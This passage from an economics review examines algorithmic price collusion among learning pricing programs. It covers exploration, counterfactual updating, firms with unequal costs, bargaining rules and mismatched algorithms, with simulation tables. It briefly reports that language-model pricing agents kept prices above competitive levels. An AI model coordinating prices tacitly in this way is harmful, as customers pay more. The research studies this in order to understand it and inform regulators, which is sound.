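At g = 1.8 the limit on ε is about 0.67. At the common setting of ε = 0.1, cooperation can last once g exceeds about 1.105. When ε is below the limit, the starting estimates determine whether the learners end up cooperating or defecting, and when it is above the limit they always defect. Without the assumption of equal starting estimates, the motion becomes chaotic, but the time shares in simulations stay close to what the formula gives. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) starts from this result and simulates players that explore at different rates.

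The formula does not carry over directly to the pricing game. In the shared-pot game, the gain from defecting is the same whether the other player cooperates or defects, but in the pricing game undercutting gains 0.0304 against a high price and 0.1049 against a low one. Coupling does still occur in the standard logit market, where *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* finds that learners without memory reach high prices when both firms change prices together, but not when their changes rarely coincide.

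Out-of-date estimates also affect the outcome for learners with memory. When two All-Defect firms reach (C,C) by chance and both charge D, each lowers its estimate for D and leaves its estimate for C unchanged. After enough of these visits, C can rank above D even though neither firm has learned anything new about C.

### Which outcome survives rare experiments

Coupling depends on both firms moving together, so experiments by one firm at a time ought to undo it eventually. Economists test this kind of claim using stochastic stability, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. Suppose both firms explore forever with a small constant probability ε. In the long run they spend some share of their time in each possible pair of Q-tables. A pair is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as ε shrinks toward zero. When ε is small, the learners should spend nearly all their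 time in pairs that are easy to enter and hard to leave through rare exploration.

The two-price game without memory shows how the argument works. Suppose δ = 0, α = 0.15, and both firms charge C and earn 0.3375. If one firm's estimate for D is 0.2229, each random undercut earns 0.3679 and raises that estimate. After ten undercuts the estimate exceeds 0.3375, and the firm switches to D. The undercuts can be separate, and the rival does not have to deviate from C.

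Getting back from joint low pricing is much harder. A firm that tries C alone earns 0.1180, less than the 0.2229 it earns when both firms price low. It earns 0.3375 only when both firms try C in the same round. Four joint attempts in a row could raise its estimate of C's value above 0.2229, but when ε is tiny the firm makes many solo attempts between joint ones, and each solo attempt lowers the estimate toward 0.1180.

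Arthur Dolgopolov proved in 2024 that only defection is stochastically stable for learners like these in the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0. Xu and Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2026 revision of their earlier paper, extends the result to any δ below 1 and to games with many prices in which the cheaper firm wins all the customers. In these games, the only stochastically stable state has both firms charging the competitive price. Leaving that state takes at least two simultaneous experiments, but a chain of single experiments leads to it from every other resting point. Xu and Zhao report that a companion paper also covers logit demand.

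The proof is hard because prices fall for a while as firms undercut each other, then jump back up. Xu and Zhao found that these jumps happen because the firms' estimates for low prices are too high. A firm that wins the market at such a price earns less than it expected, lowers the estimate and abandons the price, and its rival does the same. The proof works because each jump leaves at least one of these inflated estimates lower than before, so the table of estimates can move closer to the competitive state even when a price returns to its old level.

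The theorem describes the eventual outcome, which can take extremely long to reach. High values of δ slow learning because each update adds δ times the best estimate in the table, whatever price the firm charged. Suppose the best price is worth 6.75 and the firm experiments with a price that earns nothing. At δ = 0.95, the update pulls that price's estimate toward 0.95 × 6.75, or about 6.41, which makes it look almost as good as the best price. So experiments with profitable prices start a round of undercutting, and experiments with unprofitable prices stop it by restoring the inflated estimates.

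Xu and Zhao describe the result as a random walk. The learners start L steps from the competitive state. Each experiment moves them one step closer with probability p and one step away with probability q. If p and q differ, the expected number of experiments is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1]

For example, with L = 50, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the walk takes about 480 experiments. With p and q swapped, it takes about 19 billion. Xu and Zhao fitted this model to simulations with 100 prices and found that when both firms explore all prices at random, the walk usually drifts away from the competitive state. When they stopped even one firm from trying unprofitable prices, the drift reversed and the learners reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

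Raising δ makes the walk longer and worsens the drift. The learning rate α has a less obvious effect, and at δ = 0.75, lowering it first slowed convergence, then made it much faster, then slowed it again. A firm cannot assume that a lower learning rate will make the result either more or less competitive.

In the earlier version of the paper, Xu and Zhao ran learners with a small constant ε for a fixed time, long enough for each firm to experiment at least 10,000 times. Prices ended near the competitive level when the discount factor δ was below about 0.75, but the average price still exceeded 0.55, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, when δ was above 0.8. The theorem is right about the long-run outcome, but at the discount factors that most pricing studies use, the learners may not reach it in any useful time.

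The result also depends on how the firms explore. Under Boltzmann exploration, a firm chooses each price with a probability that rises with the price's estimated payoff, so it seldom tries prices that look bad. Once two firms charge high prices and rate low ones poorly, they almost never try the low prices that would break the pattern. Xu and Zhao report that Dolgopolov found conditions in the prisoner's dilemma under which cooperation is stochastically stable with this exploration.

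### Learning from prices not charged

Coupling and inflated estimates both arise because a learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. With counterfactual updating, the learner instead calculates after each round what every price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all its estimates.

In the example with prices of 2 and 0.5, this keeps the firms from ever returning to the high price. When both charge 0.5, each calculates that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2 falls toward zero, while its estimate for 0.5 settles at 0.625.

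John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared the two ways of updating in simulations of the 100-price market whose two equilibria appeared earlier, where cost is 2 and prices go up to 10. Their learners had δ = 0. According to Xu and Zhao, learners that updated only the price they charged reached a very high price, and learners with full counterfactual updating reached almost the lowest price.

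Full counterfactual updating requires the firm to know its demand. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also tried a version that assumes only that a firm never sells more at a higher price than at a lower one. A firm that charges 3 and sells half a unit knows that it would have sold at least half a unit at 2.50, for a profit of at least 0.25. It raises its estimate for 2.50 if that estimate is lower than the updated value based on this profit. A firm that charges 3 and sells nothing knows that it would also have sold nothing at any higher price, so it lowers its estimates for those prices. This version also ended near the lowest price.

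Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that, for learners without memory, the outcome depends on how fast a learner updates one price relative to another. At ε = 0.1 with two prices, an ordinary Q-learner updates its preferred price 19 times as often as the other. A learner that updates all prices at the same speed and keeps exploring a little ends up using only prices that survive the repeated deletion of inferior ones. In Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's market, that leaves only the two stage-game equilibria close to cost, whatever the learning rate. Xu and Zhao similarly find that counterfactual updating leads to the competitive price in their games, even without exploration.

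These proofs do not cover learners with memory. Like regret, counterfactual updating does not account for how the rival would respond to a price cut. It makes a learner better at competing in the stage game, which may not be what the firm wants.

### Where the estimates start

Xu and Zhao prove that in their games without exploration, any price can last forever if both firms charge it and rate every other price lower. The price the learners reach then depends on their starting estimates and the order in which they tried prices.

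Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave their learners very high starting estimates of what each price would earn, instead of having them explore at random. Every price then earns less than expected, so the firms try one price after another. Xu and Zhao explain that this leads to high prices because, as the estimates fall, high prices are the first to earn enough to keep a firm from switching. If both firms choose the same high price at that stage, they stop before testing the low prices properly. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the effect disappears when the learners explore at random, whether or not they also start with high estimates.

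When learners keep exploring throughout, their starting estimates matter less the more they explore. Meylahn and Schäfer used ten sets of starting estimates, including very high ones, very low ones and the correct values for each of the three equilibria. When α and ε were at least 0.1, the time shares after 200 million periods were within five percentage points of each other for nearly all settings. At lower values, the starting estimates could still affect the final result.

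### Design choices and the outcomes they favour

| Design choice | Outcome it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, slowly fading exploration | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in about half of runs, often no equilibrium otherwise | Two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues |
| Memory, quickly fading exploration | Very few collusive equilibria | Same simulations |
| Memory, constant exploration | All-Defect with the standard profits; cooperation if joint high pricing pays much more | Formula and simulations by Meylahn and Schäfer, for δ up to 0.85 |
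| Memory, one table shared by both firms | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Theorem in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, for small α and ε |
| No memory, updating only the price charged, little exploration | High prices in cycles, or one high price | Theory and simulations by Banchio and Mantegazza |
| No memory, rare random experiments forever | The competitive price, after a time that grows explosively with δ | Theorem and simulations by Xu and Zhao |
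| No memory, Boltzmann exploration | High prices under some conditions | Dolgopolov's analysis of the prisoner's dilemma |
| No memory, counterfactual updating | Competitive prices | Theorems by Banchio and Mantegazza and Xu and Zhao; simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes |
| No memory, very high starting estimates, no random exploration | High prices | Simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes; the effect vanishes with random exploration |

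## When the firms differ in cost or demand

The explanations so far assume two identical firms, which can collude in an obvious way by charging the same price and earning the same profit. If one firm has lower costs or a better product, the firms have to settle both how high prices should be overall and how to divide the profit.

Suppose firm 2's cost in the standard logit market falls from 1 to 0.25 and everything else stays the same. Solving the formulas from the first section gives these outcomes:

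| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.344 | 1.105 | 0.094 | 0.605 | 0.699 |
| Both charge firm 1's old monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.611 | 0.949 |
| Joint profit maximisation | 2.384 | 1.634 | 0.054 | 1.080 | 1.134 |

If the firms had to charge the same price, firm 1 would want 1.925 and firm 2 about 1.77. They disagree even more about how to divide the profit. Charging the same price gives them equal sales, but at 1.925 firm 1 earns 3.6 times its competitive profit, while firm 2 earns only about 1% more than its own. Firm 2 therefore has almost nothing to lose from a price war and little reason to cooperate.

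Maximising joint profit has the opposite problem, because both firms then add the same margin to their costs. Firm 1 becomes so expensive that most of its customers switch to firm 2, and its profit falls more than 40% below the competitive level. Firm 1 would accept this only in return for a side payment from firm 2, which independent pricing programs have no way to make. Human cartels can sometimes transfer profit between members. Clark and Houde found that a Canadian petrol cartel did this by adjusting the delays when prices changed, according to *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025).

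Economists have usually concluded that unequal firms find it harder to collude without talking. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) lists reasons from earlier research: firms with different costs want different things, a size gap makes punishment less credible, and private information weakens focal points. It also notes that some differences help because they give each firm a natural role. The kind of difference matters too. Martin and colleagues point out that firms with unequal capacities usually agree on the price and disagree only on the division.

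### Unequal costs in the pricing game

Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering firm 2's cost in steps, keeping the learning settings of their main experiment. To measure how the firms split the gains, they divided firm 1's profit, as a multiple of its competitive profit, by the same multiple for firm 2. A ratio above 1 means that firm 1, the less efficient firm, gained more relative to its competitive profit.

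| Firm 2's cost | Firm 2's share of competitive sales | Δ | Relative-gain ratio | Runs that were Nash equilibria (quality version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 50.0% | 0.849 | 0.997 | 50% |
| 0.875 | 54.5% | 0.841 | 1.050 | 54% |
| 0.750 | 58.8% | 0.812 | 1.121 | 52% |
| 0.625 | 62.7% | 0.781 | 1.193 | 55% |
| 0.500 | 66.2% | 0.759 | 1.265 | 56% |
| 0.250 | 72.2% | 0.713 | 1.442 | 57% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Calvano and colleagues raised the quality of firm 2's product instead of lowering its cost. They describe the effects of the two changes as almost identical. This is expected, because in the logit formula a firm's profit depends on its quality and cost only through the difference between them. A firm with cost 0.25 and quality 2 plays the same game as one with cost 1 and quality 2.75, except that all its prices are 0.75 lower. The second experiment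 therefore adds no independent evidence about demand differences.

Even in the last row, Δ is 0.713. Calvano and colleagues argue that inequality between the firms does not make coordination harder for the learners, but leads them to an outcome that does not maximise joint profit, because the less efficient firm gets more than it would at the joint maximum.

The published figures allow a rough check of that argument. If Δ measures the firms' combined profit, the last row implies that firm 1 earns about 0.18 and firm 2 about 0.83. That is nearly double firm 1's competitive profit and about 36% more than firm 2's, although firm 2 still takes about 70% of the extra profit. If firm 1's profit stayed at 0.18 and both prices were set to maximize firm 2's profit, firm 2 would earn about 0.91 and Δ would also be about 0.91. So the division of profit alone accounts for about 9 of the 14 points by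 which Δ fell. Calvano and colleagues' explanation therefore covers most of the fall, but the other 5 points suggest that the learners also coordinated slightly less well.

As the firms became more unequal, the share of runs that passed the best-reply check on the path rose from 50% to 57%, so equilibria did not become rarer. Punishments also became harsher. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price by an average of 21% in the most unequal case, compared with 13% between equal firms. The price grid may explain part of this increase. Each firm's 15 prices run from its own competitive price to its own monopoly price, and firm 1's range more than doubles, so each of its steps down is larger. Despite the harsher punishments, the share of forced cuts that were unprofitable fell by about 5 percentage points.

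In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rebuilt the original program in another programming language and again found profit gains of 70–90% and price wars after a price cut, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the basic result.

### Unequal costs when firms choose quantities

Martin and colleagues ran a more systematic test in a different game, Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. The two firms sell identical products, and the market price is 91 minus their total output. Because the products are identical, the firms maximise joint profit only if the high-cost firm produces nothing.

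They tried seven pairs of costs, each adding up to 38, from 19 and 19 to 1 and 37. This keeps total output under competition at 48, while the output that maximises joint profit rises from 36 to 45 as the costs move apart. Each learner chose among 16 outputs, from 0 to 45 in steps of 3, and remembered one round. The learning settings were close to those of Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, and each pair of costs had 1,000 runs.

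The learners produced about 40 units in total at every level of inequality, well below the competitive 48. Two checks suggest this was collusion and not a failure to learn. In one, learners without memory ended very close to the competitive outcome for all seven cost pairs, the opposite of the result in Waltman and Kaymak's quantity game.

Martin and colleagues also tested a forced deviation. They made one firm switch for a single round to its most profitable output, then followed both learned rules for 40 rounds and added up the discounted profits. Neither firm gained in more than 60% of runs. The low-cost firm gained in around 15% of runs, and both firms gained only rarely. Like Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut, this test covers only one-round deviations. Output was only about half a unit lower in the runs where a deviation was profitable, so mistakes explain very little of the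 firms' restraint in output.

### Eight ways to divide the profit

The learners face a problem in the case with costs of 10 and 28, because maximizing joint profit leaves the high-cost firm worse off than competition does. Under competition, the low-cost firm produces 33 units and the high-cost firm produces 15. The price is 43, so the low-cost firm earns 33 × 33 = 1,089 and the high-cost firm earns 15 × 15 = 225. Joint profit is highest when the low-cost firm produces 40.5 units alone and earns 1,640. The high-cost firm then earns nothing, so without a side payment it would refuse and go back to earning 225.

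Bargaining theory offers several ways two parties might share a gain. Each starts from the Pareto frontier, the set of profit pairs at which neither firm could earn more unless the other earned less. Most also need a disagreement point, the profit each firm would get if bargaining failed. Martin and colleagues tried both the competitive profit and the worst-case profit as disagreement points. The worst-case profit is the most a firm can earn when its rival produces the maximum of 45 units.

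- Equal split gives both firms the same profit.
- Equal relative gains, from Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, multiplies both firms' disagreement profits by the same factor.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, which is the distance from its disagreement profit to what it would earn as a monopolist.

The next table applies these rules to costs of 10 and 28, using Martin and colleagues' formulas to calculate the profits. The last column, the square root of their published mean squared error, shows how far each rule's prediction typically was from the learners' total profit across all seven cost pairs.

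| Rule | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm | Total | Typical error in total profit, all cost pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,089 | 225 | 1,314 | 89 |
| Joint profit maximisation | 1,640 | 0 | 1,640 | 204 |
| Each firm is the monopolist half the time | 820 | 496 | 1,316 | 203 |
| Equal split | 610 | 610 | 1,220 | 382 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from worst-case profits | 863 | 455 | 1,318 | 201 |
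| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from competitive profits | 1,136 | 291 | 1,427 | 29 |
| Equal relative gains, from worst-case profits | 1,144 | 286 | 1,430 | 26 |
| Equal relative gains, from competitive profits | 1,206 | 249 | 1,456 | 67 |

An equal split, the natural focal point for identical firms, does worst. The low-cost firm would give up almost half of its competitive profit, and total profit would be lower than under competition because the high-cost firm would produce too much.

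Martin and colleagues conclude that equal relative gains describes the learners best. The profits support this, but they don't clearly distinguish it from other rules. With costs of 10 and 28, only the last three rules give both firms more than competition does, and these three also have the smallest errors. The two best-fitting rules predict profits that differ by less than 10 for either firm. The learners may end up near the frontier where both firms gain, which would make several rules appear to fit well.

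The winning version also depends on the largest output the researchers let firms choose, here 45, because a firm's worst-case profit depends on how much its rival can produce. If the limit were 54, it would predict profits of 1,372 for the low-cost firm and 152 for the high-cost firm, which is less than the latter earns under competition. The predictions of a rule about fair division should not change this much when firms are allowed larger outputs, although the learners' behaviour might change too.

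Equal relative gains does not fit the pricing game either. If gains are measured from competitive profits, Calvano and colleagues' ratio would be exactly 1 in every row. If they are measured from worst-case profits, the ratio would be about 0.97 in the most unequal case, where it was actually 1.442. The two experiments do share a weaker pattern, in which the less efficient firm gains more, relative to competition, than the efficient one.

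The learners consistently produced more than the equal relative gains rule predicts, typically by 3 to 4 units. Joint profit maximisation comes closest to total output on average, with a typical error of about 2.4 units, but only because its predictions are too low for similar firms and too high for very different ones.

The learners could also have earned more, even though they were close to the frontier. The frontier assumes constant outputs, and with unequal costs it curves inward, so firms can earn more by taking turns. If the low-cost firm were the monopolist in three rounds out of four and the high-cost firm in the fourth, they would average 1,230 and 248, a total of 1,478. Compared with the last row of the table, the high-cost firm would earn almost the same profit and the low-cost firm 24 more. However, both firms would have to keep to a four-round schedule, which is hard to learn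 by trial and error.

### Whether unequal firms collude more or less

Martin and colleagues suggest from these runs that, with learning algorithms, dissimilar firms may be more likely to collude than similar ones, although competition authorities have treated similar firms as the most likely to collude. Whether the suggestion holds depends on how one measures collusion. The Δ figures in the following comparison are calculated from the paper's approximate profit totals and do not appear in it.

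| | Costs 19 and 19 | Costs 1 and 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit under competition | 1,152 | 1,800 |
| Maximum joint profit | 1,296 | 2,025 |
| Learners' total profit | about 1,275 | about 1,800 |
| Δ on joint profit | about 0.85 | about 0 |
| Competitive output | 48 | 48 |
| Output that maximises joint profit | 36 | 45 |
| Learners' output | above 36 | below 45 |

Equal firms captured about 85% of the possible profit gain from collusion, and the most unequal pair captured none of it. An error of 10 in the approximate total would move Δ by only about 0.07 for the equal firms and 0.04 for the most unequal pair, so rounding can't explain the difference.

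The learners look more collusive when the firms are very different if collusion is judged by output, because they produce less than a profit-maximising cartel would. Martin and colleagues rely on this comparison. The lower output harms customers. At costs of 1 and 37, a cartel would close the high-cost firm and charge 46, and the learners' price was higher than that.

The two measures give conflicting results because the high-cost firm keeps producing. The price has to stay well above 37 for that firm to make a meaningful profit, so the low-cost firm holds back output it could have produced at a cost of 1. Customers pay more than a monopolist would charge, and the extra money covers the cost of inefficient production instead of adding to profit.

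For the most unequal pair, equal relative gains measured from worst-case profits predicts a profit of about 1,751 for the low-cost firm, slightly below its competitive profit of 1,764, and about 70 for the high-cost firm, nearly double its competitive profit of 36. Martin and colleagues write that both firms earned significantly more than their competitive profits at every level of inequality. That can't be true for this pair if their total profit was about 1,800, because their competitive profits already add up to 1,800.

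The case for "more collusive" also depends on the benchmark. The joint-profit output rises from 36 to 45 because the low-cost firm's cost falls from 19 to 1, so the learners' output can go from above this benchmark to below it even if they don't restrict it more. The competitive output stays at 48, and the learners' output rose slightly toward it as the firms' costs diverged, so they restricted output slightly less.

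Martin and colleagues found a similar result with a second set of costs, keeping one firm's cost at 19 and raising the other's from 19 to 37. This change lowers competitive output from 48 to 42 and leaves joint-profit output at 36. The learners' output fell almost exactly in proportion to competitive output, with a typical error of about one percentage point. By this measure, cost inequality hardly affected how much the learners colluded.

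The evidence therefore supports only the claim that cost differences did not stop these learners from restricting output. Whether a regulator should worry more about unequal firms depends on whether it cares about the price customers pay or the profit firms gain. A low-cost firm can use a simpler test and compare its profit with what it would earn under competition. Neither Δ nor total output gives this comparison.

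### How people handle the same problem

People do much worse than the learners at this game when they can't talk. *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (Fischer and Normann, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which people played quantity games with unequal costs, which are special cases of Martin and colleagues' set-up. Without communication, the players produced essentially the competitive quantities. When they could communicate, they colluded, and the inefficient firm gained at the expense of the efficient one.

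Fischer's earlier analysis of these experiments, in *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, adds that nearly all the gains from talking went to the inefficient firm. Equal split fits the learners worst, but in that analysis it was the only bargaining solution that predicted people's results well. The 2019 version, however, reports that the bargaining solutions did not predict outcomes satisfactorily. Equal split appeals to people who talk about fairness, and a Q-learner never sees its rival's profit.

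The efficient firm did better when its human player had earned the role in a contest than when the role was assigned at random. Payoffs alone don't easily explain this, because the costs and possible profits are the same either way. A Q-learner has no equivalent of feeling entitled to a larger share, and its share depends on its costs, settings and past experiments.

The comparison is not entirely fair to people, who play far fewer rounds than the hundreds of thousands that Q-learners need. Still, it weakens the common inference that because human players who don't communicate fail to collude when their costs differ, pricing algorithms will fail too.

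Language models that set prices seem to resemble the Q-learners here. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that Fish and co-authors (2025) found prices above the competitive level among such agents even when the firms' products differed in quality. For a Q-learner in the logit market, a quality advantage and a cost advantage of the same size produce the same profits and so the same learning problem. A language model might respond to the two differently, because it reads a description of its market and may treat "your costs are lower" and "customers prefer your product" as different situations.

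## When the algorithms differ from one another

The unequal firms in those experiments still ran the same pricing program, which real rivals are unlikely to do. Some differences between programs eliminate collusive pricing. Others leave prices high and change only which firms earn the extra profit. In a few cases, using different programs raises prices that would have stayed low if the firms had used the same one.

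### Different learning and exploration rates

In the two-price game, a firm's learning rate α affects how easily cooperation breaks down. Suppose both firms play Win-Stay-Lose-Shift at δ = 0.95, and firm 2 cuts its price at random. At α = 0.15, as in the earlier calculation, firm 1's estimate for the high price falls to 6.701, still above the 6.672 it assigns to undercutting. At α = 0.25 it falls to 6.668, and firm 1 starts to undercut. The threshold is an α of about 0.24. A firm with α = 0.05 would start to undercut only after about five such accidents in quick succession. If a firm above the threshold competes with one below it, the faster learner can end cooperation after a single accident, however slowly the other learns.

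Each firm's best reply depends on how much its rival explores, so when exploration rates differ, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is an equilibrium only if the larger rate is below 0.292. For example, when firm 1 explores with probability 0.4 and firm 2 with probability 0.1, firm 2 gains about 0.045 immediately by undercutting and loses only 0.024 later, because firm 1's random prices would often have interrupted cooperation anyway. If firm 1 undercuts, it gains 0.034 and loses 0.082. So only the firm that explores less has a reason to undercut.

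These are calculations from the standard profits, not simulations. In the nearest published result, which concerns learners without memory, Xu and Zhao found that stopping just one firm from trying unprofitable prices brought both firms down to the competitive price.

### Price changes at different moments

In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, two firms change their prices at random times. Whenever one does, the other changes its price at the same moment with probability q. The firms always move together at q = 1 and practically never do at q = 0. Both change prices equally often on average, so the study does not cover a firm that reprices every hour against one that reprices every week.

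Learners without memory stop sustaining high prices as q falls. In the earlier example with prices of 2 and 0.5, both firms return to 2 after four rounds and stay there because they switch together. If only firm 1 switches to 2, it sells nothing until its next turn, so its estimate for the high price drops from 1 to 0.85. That is below its estimate of about 0.95 for the low price, so it goes back to 0.5. In one illustrative run, two learners alternated between high and low prices for 100,000 simultaneous updates. After the researchers staggered the updates, the learners charged low prices most of the time.

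For learners with memory, the result depends on what they observe about their rival's price. The study used the standard 15-price game and gave each learner a million updates. When each learner observed its rival's current price, Δ stayed very high even at q = 0. When it observed only the rival's average price since its own last change, Δ at low q was barely above the level that random pricing produces. A plausible reason is that averaging hides undercutting. A rival that spends half the interval at 1.925 and half at 1.473 has almost the same average as one that holds 1.70 throughout.

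The sample is small, with ten runs for each value of q. The study also tests for punishment only indirectly, by checking whether a clustering program can separate trained learners' responses to a price cut from those of untrained learners. This can show that trained learners respond in a regular way, but not that their response makes undercutting unprofitable. Still, the difference in results between the two kinds of information is large, and it is consistent with Klein's results, in which learners that took turns setting prices saw the rival's current price and often kept prices high.

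### One firm adopts first

A firm that installs a learning algorithm will often face a rival that still follows a fixed rule. *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, by Xu (not the Xu of Xu and Zhao), studies this case. The learner's task is easier than usual because its rival's rule never changes. If the rival responds to the learner's last price p by charging g(p), a patient learner should settle on the p that maximises its profit given that response. Raising its price is worthwhile if the rival will follow.

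Xu tested four rules in the standard logit market, with a price grid that includes the exact competitive and monopoly prices. Each rule had 1,000 runs, and every run settled at the predicted prices:

| Rival's rule | Learner's price | Rival's price | Learner's Δ | Rival's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-round reply to the learner's last price | 1.70 | 1.59 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| One grid step below the learner's last price | 1.925 | 1.89 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
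| Monopoly price if the learner charged it last round, otherwise the competitive price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match the learner's last price, up to a ceiling of 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

If both firms followed either of the first two rules, they would end at the competitive price. When one firm adopts a learning algorithm instead, both prices rise. The other firm gains more, because it prices just below the learner and takes more of the customers.

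Xu then let the second firm adopt a learner too. When that firm's rule had been to match up to a ceiling, the switch raised both firms' Δ from about 0.6 to about 0.9. When its rule had been to undercut, the switch lowered its own Δ by about 0.3 and hardly changed the first firm's. With the undercutting rule, both firms earn nothing extra if neither adopts and about 0.85 each if both do. If only one adopts, it earns 0.84 and the other earns 1.15. So each firm wants to adopt only if its rival does not, which makes this a game of chicken. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one firm adopts, and a mixed equilibrium in which, by Xu's formula, each adopts with a probability of about 0.74. The firms therefore face a second problem of equilibrium selection, over who buys the software.

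The price rise depends on the learner putting enough weight on future profits and exploring for long enough. Against the undercutting rule, the monopoly price is the learner's resting point only if δ is above 0.915. At δ = 0.5, prices settled around 1.70 and 1.66. When exploration faded ten times faster, the learner typically settled at about 1.77 to 1.81. The rival must also keep to its rule for the hundreds of thousands of periods that learning takes.

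### A simple method that beats Q-learning

If the second firm can choose any program, it may choose one that profits at the first firm's expense. Den Boer and colleagues tested this with Exp3, one of the memoryless algorithms described earlier. They adapted it to discounted profits and proved a bound on its regret that holds whatever the rival does. Then they played it against Calvano and colleagues' Q-learner, with 1,000 runs for each pairing.

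The next table shows Δ for the firm in each row at δ = 0.9999. This Δ is calculated from discounted profits over the first 84,516 periods, so it includes the cost of learning.

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Exp3 earns more than Q-learning whatever the rival uses, but both firms earn less when both use Exp3 than when both use Q-learning, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.95 the four entries lie between 0.48 and 0.50, because too few periods count for either program to learn.

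The result is a strong argument against letting a Q-learner learn in a live market, but it is weaker evidence about a trained one. Under the study's exploration schedule, the Q-learner still chooses prices at random 71% of the time after those 84,516 periods. Its Δ of 0.49 against a copy of itself is what two firms earn by pricing at random. Exp3 mostly learned how to price against a rival that was still experimenting.

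### Partners that trained elsewhere

Calvano and colleagues suggested training a pricing program before using it, but a firm can train it only against a simulated rival. According to den Boer and colleagues, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in 2022 that collusion breaks down when firms carry learned strategies from the training environment into the market.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) find in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that two separately trained Q-learners that stop learning can earn less than the competitive profit. This agrees with the sharp fall in Δ when Calvano and colleagues swapped their learners' partners, although those learners kept learning and recovered most of the loss. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang put the recovery in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds, which is more than a year if prices change every 15 minutes.

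The two findings conflict less than they seem to. When algorithms that were not trained together first compete, high prices disappear. Whether high prices return depends on whether the algorithms keep learning and whether the market stays the same for long enough.

### Choosing an algorithm as a game

Luo and colleagues ask what firms would pick if they chose their programs deliberately, knowing that they would meet strangers. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, which gave 1,000 strategies, and sorted them by two measures. One is how well a strategy does with the partner it trained with, and the other is how well it does against a rival that plays the best reply to it. They kept three groups:

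- Less colluding strategies earned little extra profit even with their training partners.
- Colluding strategies did well with their partners, but a best-replying rival could exploit them.
- Robust colluding strategies did well in both tests.

Each firm has ten options: a randomly initialised learner, or one of three groups combined with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Each combination was simulated many times to find the game's Nash equilibria, with strategies redrawn whenever two had trained together. Profits are averaged over 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

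When both firms have a cost of 1, one equilibrium has both choose a colluding strategy and the fastest learning rate, which gives a Δ of about 0.70. In another, each firm randomises about evenly between that choice and robust colluding strategies with various learning rates, and Δ is about 0.50. Two strategies that had trained together reached a Δ above 0.80 with little or no adjustment. Against an opponent drawn at random from the ten options, none earned a Δ above 0.41.

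The best learning rate depends on what the strategy already knows. Exploitable strategies did better with fast learning, which lets them stop cooperating with a rival that takes advantage, while robust strategies did better with slow learning, which preserves what they already know. Luo and colleagues also tried a finer grid of learning rates and found that the collusive outcome did not depend on both firms choosing the same rate.

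Collusion between equal firms is therefore possible without a shared design, but it is easily weakened. When both firms' costs fell to 0.8, an equilibrium appeared in which both choose less collusive strategies, and Δ dropped. Starting the algorithms with lower estimates of future profit, which amounts to expecting less cooperation, moved the equilibrium toward robust strategies and also lowered Δ.

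When the firms' costs were 1 and 0.8, prices did not stay high. The low-cost firm always chose a less collusive strategy, usually with the slowest learning rate, and the high-cost firm mostly chose robust ones. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of 0.76 with a much larger cost gap. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to firms choosing their strategies rationally. That may be right, but their programs also had not trained against each other beforehand and had only 10,000 rounds to adapt, so rational choice is not the only difference between the studies. They also assume that each firm knows the other's cost.

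The choice of learning algorithm matters as well as its settings. Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of UCB that conditions on past prices. UCB strategies colluded more strongly with each other than Q-learners did, but a Q-learner starting from random estimates was a best reply to most of them. A firm that picked UCB because it produced high prices in testing would be vulnerable to a rival that picked a different algorithm.

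### High prices without threats

In all these cases, a more competitive rival puts the high price at risk. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that a mismatch between algorithms can instead support high prices. In their main model, the firm with the lower price makes every sale, costs are zero and customers buy at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. Prices are multiples of 1/k, and neither firm charges more than 2/k in any equilibrium of the one-shot game.

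The first firm uses any no-regret algorithm. The second draws its price every round from one fixed probability distribution, so it cannot threaten or punish the first. If the second firm earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random, both firms provably earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit, however fine the price grid, even though the first firm can undercut the second.

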